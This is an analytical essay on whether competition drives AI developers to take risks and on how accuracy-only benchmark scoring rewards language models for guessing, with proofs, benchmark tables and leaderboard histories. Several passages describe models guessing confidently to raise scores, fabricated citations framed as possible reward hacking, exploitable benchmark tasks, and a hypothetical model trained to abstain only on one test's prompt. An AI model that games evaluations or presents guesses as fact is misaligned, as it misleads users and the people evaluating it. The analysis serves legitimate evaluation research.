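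The paper's evidence therefore doesn't fully support its title. Being ahead or behind may affect how much risk people accept, but the more consistent finding is that people cut corners in response to a rival who does. The experiment also can't show that competition makes people act less safely, because nobody played without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limitation and describe their results as associations rather than causal effects.

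### Language models playing the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven language models playing a version of the game with the human participants over the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, against 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human rate of 56%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

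Similar averages could come from very different behavior. Human choices were spread over almost the whole range, while most models followed a few patterns. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, all controlled by the same model, and recorded how often it chose Unsafe in each position. In some of these races, they told the model that its company's executive had a particular attitude to risk.

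| Model | Executive's attitude to risk | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | Not stated | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | Cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | Moderate | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | Bold | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Not stated | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

Without instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind. When the instructions described a bold executive, the model chose Unsafe most often when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect that this second pattern is the same artifact that affects the human data, because a model that often plays Unsafe is more likely to be ahead. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices. The instructions had a much larger effect than position. In two-player races, the rate of Unsafe choices was 50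 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest executive than with the most cautious one, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, it chose Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%.

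They also reanalyzed the human data and got almost the same coefficients, including −0.295 for the player's position. This confirms the original calculation but doesn't replicate the finding, because the data came from the same people.

These results have little bearing on how AI companies behave. A model playing a company in a short game has no investors, staff or product to lose, and a sentence in its instructions can affect its behavior more than its place in the race does.

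### From individuals to companies

If most of the rewards go to the top few developers, a developer just behind them has more to gain from taking a risk than one in the lead or at the bottom, however its executives feel about risk. The same incentive applies to people, and the weightlifting results are evidence that competitors with a lot at stake can respond to it without being told to.

The psychology of weightlifters is less likely to carry over to AI developers. A weightlifter in the lead may fail because of nerves, but being in first place does not make a company's training run go wrong. Weightlifters also choose each weight within minutes, know from experience roughly how likely they are to lift it, and can see their rivals' results. Developers commit computing power months in advance, without knowing the odds of success or what their rivals will have released by the time the model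 is ready. Several executives and investors may have to agree, which could prevent impulsive bets or, if they all feel the same pressure, make a large one possible.

A weightlifter on the last attempt has no later chance to catch up, and a fund manager's year ends in December. A leaderboard stays open, so a trailing developer can improve gradually, which makes gambling less attractive to developers than to athletes. But a developer can also keep a failed model off the leaderboard, while a weightlifter's failed attempt uses up one of six chances. This difference makes gambling more attractive to developers.

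How people responded to a rival's Unsafe move may be more relevant to companies than how they responded to their own position. A company can see when a competitor releases a model early or with less testing, and it can match that decision much more quickly than it can develop a new training method. This would encourage companies throughout the industry, including the leaders, to do less safety work, even if no developer took more risk because of its rank.

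### AI developers that lag behind

The best available data on real AI developers measure how much they improve, not how much risk they take. Raman and colleagues examined 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers got a new top-rated model on Arena. In each of eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, they measured how far the developer's old model had trailed the best rival and how much higher the new model scored than the old one.

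Developers gained more where they had been further behind. A gap 10 points larger was associated with an additional gain of 4.8 points, after controlling for each developer's usual performance in a category and for general progress in that quarter. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and strongest among those with weaker models overall.

Chance could produce some of this pattern. If random variation in the votes makes an old model's rating too low, the gap looks too large, and so does the gain when a new model replaces it. To estimate this effect, Raman and colleagues randomly divided 116,257 Arena votes into two halves and rated the same models separately on each, so any gain from one half to the other was noise. This noise produced an apparent gain of about 1 point for every 10 points of gap, compared with 4.8 in the real data. The estimate is rough because the votes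 covered only four months and three of the eight categories.

Trailing developers do seem to catch up, which means they gain more on average, but risk depends on how widely their gains vary. Suppose one trailing developer improves by 5 points with every release, and another improves by 10 points half of the time and not at all the other half. Both gain 5 points on average, so they would look the same in this analysis, although only the second is taking a risk.

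The method also leaves out many failed gambles. Raman and colleagues counted a new model only if it became its developer's highest-rated one, so a risky model that scored worse than its predecessor or was never released would not appear in the data. If trailing developers did gamble, the data would include mostly their successes, making those developers look unusually good at catching up.

It is unclear whether rivals are the reason for the improvement. A developer can be far behind in mathematics because its own model is weak or because another developer's is exceptionally strong. Raman and colleagues separated the two and found no sign that stronger rivals led to stronger new models. Developers improved most where their own models had been weak, perhaps because the first gains in a neglected area are the easiest, and a company might do the same without a leaderboard.

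A proper test would compare the spread of results among leading developers with the spread among trailing ones. It would need to include abandoned training runs and models that performed worse than expected. Leaderboards do not record those, and developers have little reason to publish them.

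## Why scoring by accuracy alone makes guessing pay

It is still uncertain whether falling behind makes AI developers gamble. The case that scoring rules encourage AI models to guess is stronger, and it does not depend on developers having rivals. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this case in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and revised it for the journal *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that models start to hallucinate in pretraining, when they learn to predict text, and that hallucinations persist because developers judge models on accuracy.

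### A guess can only raise the score

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a model that is asked for a stranger's birthday and has no information about it. A guess of September 10 has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and under accuracy scoring a wrong date gets the same score as declining to answer.

If *p* is the probability that the model's best guess is right, the expected scores are

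$$\text{answer: } p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p \qquad\qquad \text{abstain: } 0$$

Answering is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero, and Kalai and colleagues prove that some answer always meets this condition. Every question has a finite number of plausible responses, at least one of which earns full credit, so they cannot all have a zero chance of being right. Guessing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it never scores worse than abstaining and sometimes scores better.

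Guessing improves a model's expected score however much the model knows. A model that can search the web still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing. Accuracy scoring also favors false precision. On a question that asks for a date, "September 30" might score a point, while "sometime in autumn" scores nothing even if it is true.

The proof assumes that abstaining never earns credit, but on some tests it does. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a question about a Christian and a Muslim whom witnesses saw running from a bombing. A model that is asked who planted the bomb gets credit for answering that it can't tell.

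On most tests, though, the rule can rank the less trustworthy of two models first. Kalai and colleagues imagine Model A, which signals when it is uncertain and never hallucinates, and Model B, which is the same except that it guesses when uncertain. Model B's expected accuracy is higher on any test that includes questions where both are uncertain.

### Why models have errors to make

The scoring rule explains why a model would offer a doubtful answer, but not why pretraining leaves it with so many false ones. Some come from errors in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce errors even if the text had none.

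They do this by comparing writing with a simpler task. Imagine a list of statements, half of them valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text and half of them errors picked at random. The task is to label each statement as valid or not. Any language model can do this job if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

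$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of the list it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and their true total probability. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

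The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often an error appears in each task. If the model mistakes an error for a valid statement, it must write that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's probability in the list, 1/(2|E|). The model can also make the opposite mistake and give a valid statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, most of the missing probability goes to errors. Both kinds of misclassification therefore lead the model to write errors.

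#### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are hard to predict because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling patterns from examples and apply them to new words, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's.

The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on the fact that if a birthday never appears in the training data, we can imagine drawing the true date at random after training. No classifier can then do better than a coin flip on that person, an error rate of one half. The theorem doubles this rate, so a calibrated model will be wrong nearly every time it gives a date for someone whose birthday it never saw.

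It remains to estimate how often such questions come up. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be entirely new. With this estimate, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of the *N* training examples that are one-off facts and min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. If 20% of 100 million examples are birthdays that appear once, each with 364 possible wrong dates, a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong at least 18% of the time. The same formula says nothing useful about the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training data and which models rarely get wrong.

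Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship on simple models that predict each word from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about movies and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 50% of the models' output. The rate stayed below the share of one-off facts because the models also became less calibrated, which lowers the bound. They also made models overconfident on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced false statements by up to 40%.

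One-off facts don't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references, even though most books and articles are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the model stores facts poorly, which is another reason it might fail to recognize an error.

The theorems also don't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer some questions using a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but a finished assistant doesn't need to predict text well.

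### How selection preserves the guesses

Developers have many ways to make a model more careful after pretraining. According to Kalai and colleagues, however, developers judge these methods by headline accuracy, which they also use to choose among datasets, architectures and algorithms. In one of the researchers' tests, a simple consistency check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions. It also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a team that compared only accuracy scores would reject it.

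To find out how common such scoring is, they reviewed four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. Between them, these used ten benchmarks.

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench | Some on WildBench, none on the others |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, BBH, MATH (hardest level), MuSR | None |
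| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. It may still discourage admitting uncertainty, because its instructions reserve a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user but allow a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

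*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same pattern in four older tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K). It also notes that the incentive to guess is strongest on multiple-choice questions, where a random pick has a fair chance of being right. With four options that chance is 25%, while on an open question a model gets credit only if it can produce the right answer itself.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose the leaderboards for their influence rather than at random. Some of HELM's hundreds of evaluations accept "I don't know". On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, it is unclear when a model should abstain. The survey is also becoming outdated, since the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025 and Artificial Analysis's current index includes a test that rewards models for avoiding false answers.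 But all-or-nothing tests still make up half of that index's weight.

### Two models on the same questions

SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues gave them to two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, first with no mention of scoring and then with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
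| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini would rank above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Adding the instruction put GPT-5-mini ahead. o4-mini's original lead therefore came from guessing more readily rather than from better knowledge.

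OpenAI published similar figures from its own testing, in which o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong. Three of the *Nature* paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and the comparison makes the company's newer product look better, but anyone can repeat it because the questions and code are public.

The table also shows that most of the extra guesses were wrong. When GPT-5-mini could choose whether to answer, 43% of its answers were right. The instruction to guess added about 62 answers per 100 questions but only about 6 right ones, a success rate of roughly 9%. Scoring by accuracy rewards those 6 right answers without penalizing the 56 additional false ones that a person relying on the model would have to put up with.

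*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better benchmarks can't solve the problem, because a language model can't detect when it lacks grounds for an answer and so can't know when to abstain. If that were entirely true, GPT-5-mini would have abstained at random, and extra guesses would have been right as often as the answers it gave. Evidently it could detect to some extent when it lacked grounds. The objection is right that this ability is limited, since more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were still wrong.

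### A higher average, not a gamble

The length of a test changes how much luck is involved in guessing, but not the average gain. Suppose a model knows two-thirds of the answers on a test and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others, independently. With *n* unknown answers, guessing adds 0.2*n* right answers on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{n \times 0.2 \times 0.8}$$

| | Long test | Short test |
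|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,000 | 30 |
| Unknown answers | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average gain in right answers | 200 | 2 |
| Average gain in score | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |
| Standard deviation of the gain | 0.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Chance of gaining nothing | Practically zero | 11% |

On the long test, the gain from guessing has a 95% chance of being between about 5.8 and 7.5 points. Even on the short test, a model can't score lower by guessing than by abstaining.

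A developer would therefore gain from guessing even if it had no competitors. One that was trailing might also want the variance.

Deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer would separate the two motives. A guess with a 20% chance of success would then gain nothing on average, because the expected gain (0.2 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 0.25). A developer rewarded for its score would have no reason to want such guesses. A developer trying to overtake a leader on the short test might still want them, because they would make its score vary with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. On the long test, the standard deviation would be 0.5 points, too little to overturn a sizable lead.

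Rankings add pressure to guess when wrong answers carry no penalty. Suppose one developer's model knows 2,100 of the 3,000 answers and abstains on the rest, for a score of 70%. A rival's model knows only 2,000 but guesses on the rest with a 20% success rate, so it can expect 73.3%. The better-informed model is now almost certain to rank second. If it starts guessing at the same success rate, it can expect 76% and regains first place. The order is then the same as if both had abstained, but the two models give about 1,500 more wrong answers between them, and neither developer can stop guessing alone without losing points.

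### Training rewards and leaderboards

A leaderboard scores a finished model and doesn't change how it behaves. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Training changes a model's behavior, and developers may reward right answers in training for reasons unrelated to public rankings.

Experiments confirm that the training reward has a large effect. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, using different rewards. In the table, "Right or nothing" gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "Errors penalized" gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

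| Model | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None, only a prompt allowing abstention | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right or nothing | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Errors penalized | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None, only a prompt allowing abstention | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right or nothing | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
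| Llama-3.1-8B | Errors penalized | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |

The right-or-nothing reward eliminated abstention in both models, as the dominance argument predicts. Qwen made more errors, but Llama made fewer because it had rarely abstained to begin with and gained many right answers.

This result didn't involve a leaderboard, and training without accuracy rewards can also produce guessing. When Gao and colleagues trained the models to imitate correct answers, with no reward, abstentions also fell to zero. The examples always contained an answer, so the models learned to always give one.

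Developers also have good reasons to avoid rewarding abstention during training. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss of right answers under the error penalty to an "abstention trap." Early in training, the model's attempts at many questions include wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. Training then favors abstaining, and the model may stop trying before it discovers what it could have answered. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports the same danger for reasoning, since a model that abstains on hard questions gets no practice at them. A developer could choose the right-or-nothing reward for this reason alone.

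Rewarding a model for abstaining when it is unsure can make its answers more reliable but lower its rank on an accuracy leaderboard. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), adjusting the reward for abstaining gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B as much reward for expressing uncertainty as for being right. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and its success rate on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. But right answers as a share of all questions, which is what an accuracy leaderboard measures, fell from about 22% to 18%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the same calculation gives a fall from about 49% to 44%.

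Leaderboards may therefore influence models by affecting which training methods developers keep. But evidence about those decisions is missing. Neither version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues documents a developer rejecting a more careful model because of its accuracy score.

Comparing models before and after further training doesn't settle the question either. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open models at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in models fresh from pretraining to 56.7% in those with further training. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it wasn't. The models with further training may have been better at following an instruction to provide citations. Naboulsi notes that showing that a reward causes the fabrication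 would require changing the reward during training.

### Users' interests

Accuracy scores are evidently not the only influence on developers' decisions. Developers also have customers, who may leave if a model misleads them. In its published guidelines, OpenAI prefers that its models admit uncertainty rather than confidently give information that may be wrong. It also released GPT-5-mini even though the model abstained so often that it scored lower on SimpleQA than its predecessor.

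One instruction reduced GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63.2% to 1.5%, which suggests that a developer could sell a cautious model that still guesses on tests. This works only if the test prompt tells the model to guess. If a leaderboard uses questions without that instruction and scores them by accuracy, the developer has to choose between a higher score and a more careful default. Most users don't mention how bad an error would be, so the default determines how readily the model guesses when they ask a question.

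It is harder to say how much customers value caution. They notice an unhelpful "I don't know" at once, but may never discover that a confident answer was false. If this leads them to prefer confident answers, a developer that ignored leaderboards could still end up with a model that guesses.

### When a failed attempt costs little

Scoring a failed attempt the same as no attempt, at zero, is sometimes reasonable. In SWE-bench, models try to fix problems in real software, and a fix gets credit if the program then passes a set of tests. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of producing a fix that would save an engineer five hours, and running the tests takes five minutes. On average, an attempt saves 30 minutes of work and takes 5 minutes to test. Most attempts fail, but the engineer can see which ones failed and discard them, so the model should try.

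The calculation changes if some failures go undetected. If one failed fix in ten passes the tests anyway and later takes ten hours to repair, the average time spent per attempt rises by 54 minutes, and the model should no longer try. Such cases are not rare in benchmarks. Naboulsi cites an audit of 1,968 tasks by Zhong and colleagues (2026) that found 16% were exploitable.

As models do more work on their own, failed attempts can also cause damage that no test score records. AutomationBench-AA, part of Artificial Analysis's index, does give a zero for a forbidden side effect, but it also gives a zero to a model that recognizes the danger and leaves the task alone, because that model meets none of the objectives.

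## What happened when a major leaderboard penalized wrong answers

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts a point for every wrong answer. Two months later, the firm added its results to the Intelligence Index. Developers were still competing for rank, but wrong answers on one test now lowered their scores. If models had been guessing because of the scoring rule, they should have abstained more after this change.

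### How the test works

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or too easy (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Each question has a short, exact answer that only an expert should know. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

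Models must answer from memory, without search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second language model then sorts the responses into four groups. On the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty counts as no attempt.

If a model gets *c* of the *n* questions right and *i* wrong, its net score is

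$$100 \times \frac{c-i}{n}$$

Partial answers and abstentions score zero. A guess with probability *p* of being right adds *p* − (1 − *p*) points to the net score on average, which is positive only when *p* is above the break-even probability of 50%.

The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct:

$$\frac{i}{n-c}$$

A rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 91% of the time. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash is smart, fast, and weirdly dishonest* points out that this doesn't mean 91% of all its answers were false.

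A model that never answers has a rate of zero, so the rate alone rewards not answering. In June 2026, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' table, at 1%.

### The first results

Only three of the 36 models in the launch results scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The table shows some of the published percentages as responses per 100 questions.

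| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | Just above 0 |
| A model that never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | About −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly than either, but ranked first because it abstained more often.

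A model that never answered would have placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but none of the models they tested came close to never answering. The most cautious attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), attributes the high rates to accuracy scoring on other benchmarks, as Kalai and colleagues did. The results fit that explanation, because most models guessed when unsure even though all were prompted to abstain.

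### What a wrong answer costs in the index

The Intelligence Index uses accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) as separate components instead of the net score. In version 4.0, released in January 2026, each had a weight of 6.25%, according to VentureBeat.

Accuracy has since gained weight relative to non-hallucination. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) presented version 4.1 as a shift toward agent tasks. That version gave accuracy a weight of 8% and non-hallucination 4%. Version 4.2 raised these weights to 10% and 5% in September, and version 5.0 kept them in October.

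To find when a guess pays under these rules, let *c* and *i* now stand for the shares of questions a model gets right and wrong, so that the hallucination rate is *h* = *i*/(1 − *c*). With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the test contributes

$$w_1c + w_2(1-h)$$

to the index. Suppose the model guesses on a small share ε of the questions where it would otherwise abstain, and each guess has probability *p* of being right. Accuracy rises by ε*p*. The hallucination rate rises by approximately

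$$\varepsilon\,\frac{(1-p)+hp}{1-c}$$

The term 1 − *p* comes from the new wrong answers. The term *hp* comes from the new right answers, because each one takes a question out of the group that the model didn't get right, and the model's existing errors become a larger share of that group.

The guess raises the index if *w*₁*p* is greater than *w*₂[(1 − *p*) + *hp*]/(1 − *c*). Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

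$$p^* = \frac{w_2}{w_1(1-c)+w_2(1-h)}$$

Take a model with an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 25% under version 5.0:

$$p^* = \frac{5}{10\times0.40+5\times0.75} \approx 0.65$$

To maximize its score on the index, this model should answer only when it is at least 65% sure. Deducting about 1.8 points for each wrong answer would set the same threshold, so the model has to be more cautious to do well on the index than on the test's own net score.

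Under version 4.0, the formula can give a very strange result. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so

$$p^* = \frac{6.25}{6.25\times0.46+6.25\times0.12} \approx 1.7$$

No probability can be higher than 1, so replacing an abstention with an answer would have lowered the model's index score, even if the answer was certain to be right.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 54 of every 100 questions correctly and about 40.5 incorrectly, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 5.5. Answering those 5.5 correctly would have raised its accuracy to 59.5% and added 0.34 points to the index. But every response it didn't get right would then have been a wrong answer, which would have raised its hallucination rate to 100% and subtracted 0.75 points. Google could still have raised the model's score by correcting its errors, which improves both accuracy and the hallucination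 rate.

Equal weights also gave too much credit for declining to answer. On these two components, a model that never answered would have scored 6.25 of the 12.5 available points, more than any model whose hallucination rate was higher than its accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro would have scored 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 about 5.3. A model that never answered would fail the rest of the index, but a developer could in principle train a model to decline only when it sees this kind of prompt.

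When accuracy is weighted twice as heavily as non-hallucination, a model would score higher by declining every question only if its hallucination rate were more than double its accuracy. That would still have been barely true of GPT-5 at launch, but it is no longer true of the leading models.

### Enough to change first place

A 5% weight is small, but it can decide a close ranking. On October 28, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the index with 59 points. Claude Opus 5.5 was next with 58, according to Franzen (2026) in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*.

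Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's current results page, gives Carbon a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, and Opus 5.5 a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports the same hallucination rates in its comparison of the two models. We can calculate each model's accuracy and its contribution to the index from the net score and hallucination rate.

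| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (calculated) | 59% | 65% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 50% |
| Index points from this test | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| Points if accuracy had the full 15% weight | 8.8 | 9.8 |

If the index had scored the test on accuracy alone, Carbon would have lost 1.5 points and Opus 5.5 would have gained 0.8, a swing of 2.3 points. Carbon led by 59 to 58 after rounding, so its actual lead was at most 2 points, and Opus 5.5 would have ranked first. The penalty therefore put Carbon, the more cautious model, on top, assuming both developers would have released the same models without it.

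At their current accuracy and hallucination rates, Carbon gains from another guess if that guess is at least 58% likely to be right, while Opus 5.5 needs 84%. The models that guess most therefore have the strongest incentive to cut back.

### Successive models from each developer

The table below follows four developers. Figures marked "calculated" come from the published net score and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate, and could be off by a few points because of rounding.

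| Developer | Model | Date of figures | Questions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | Original | 54% | 88% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | Original | 55% | About 50% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Revised | – | 4% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | Revised | 59% (calculated) | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | November 2025 | Original | 39% | 81% |
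| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | January 2026 | Original | – | 51% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Original | 57% | 86% (calculated) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Original | – | 92% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Original | – | 51% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Revised | – | 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | Original | 36% | 48% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | Original | 43% | 58% |
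| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Original | 67% | 73% (calculated) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | Revised | 65% (calculated) | 50% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | November 2025 | Original | 39% | 64% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Original | – | 17% |

#### The change of questions

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original questions with a revised set of 3,000. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. The firm warns that scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, so we can't tell from the table whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (59%) guesses more than GPT-6 Astra (51%).

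Claude Fable 5.1 has results on both question sets. Its accuracy and net score imply a hallucination rate of about 73% on the original questions and 69% on the revised ones, a difference that rounding alone could produce. This suggests that the new questions didn't drastically change hallucination rates, though one model is weak evidence.

The firm has also twice changed the model that grades the answers. This may be why Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 54% in January and 56% in a March table from Artificial Analysis. The same table lists a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, compared with 48% at launch, which looks more like missing data than a real improvement. Differences of a few points in these figures don't mean much.

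#### Google and xAI

Gemini 3 Pro came out in the same month as the test, too late for Google to have trained it in response. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model took first place with a net score of 13, despite a hallucination rate of 88%, because it was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4.

Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed in February 2026. The hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points while accuracy stayed almost the same, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The newer model gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, and it did so by abstaining more often rather than by knowing more. Under the index's weights at the time, the lower hallucination rate added about 2.4 points to its score. The model led by four points, so it would have ranked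 first without them.

On September 3, Google's best model was tenth on the index, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) quotes a mocking post by Meta's chief AI officer that read "gemini who?" Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes its gains to "lower hallucinations and stronger agentic capabilities". These gains came before the questions changed, so the new questions can't fully explain Argon's 4% rate.

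Caution was only a small part of Google's recovery, however. Argon scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Argon's hallucination rate on the original questions was also about 4%, the fall from 50% accounts for about 2 of those points. Carbon, released in October, guessed more than Argon but ranked higher because it was better at other things.

Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 are further apart than the two Gemini 3 models. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate of any model, at 17%.

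#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's models got worse before they improved. GPT-5.1, which came out just before the test, had a rate of 51%. The rate rose to about 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after the index began counting errors. It did not return to 51% until GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026.

That last change helped OpenAI in the ranking. GPT-6 Astra scored 53, six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), its accuracy also rose by four points. The lower hallucination rate added about 2 points to the index, and the higher accuracy added 0.4. Without the lower hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 51 and would not have tied for first.

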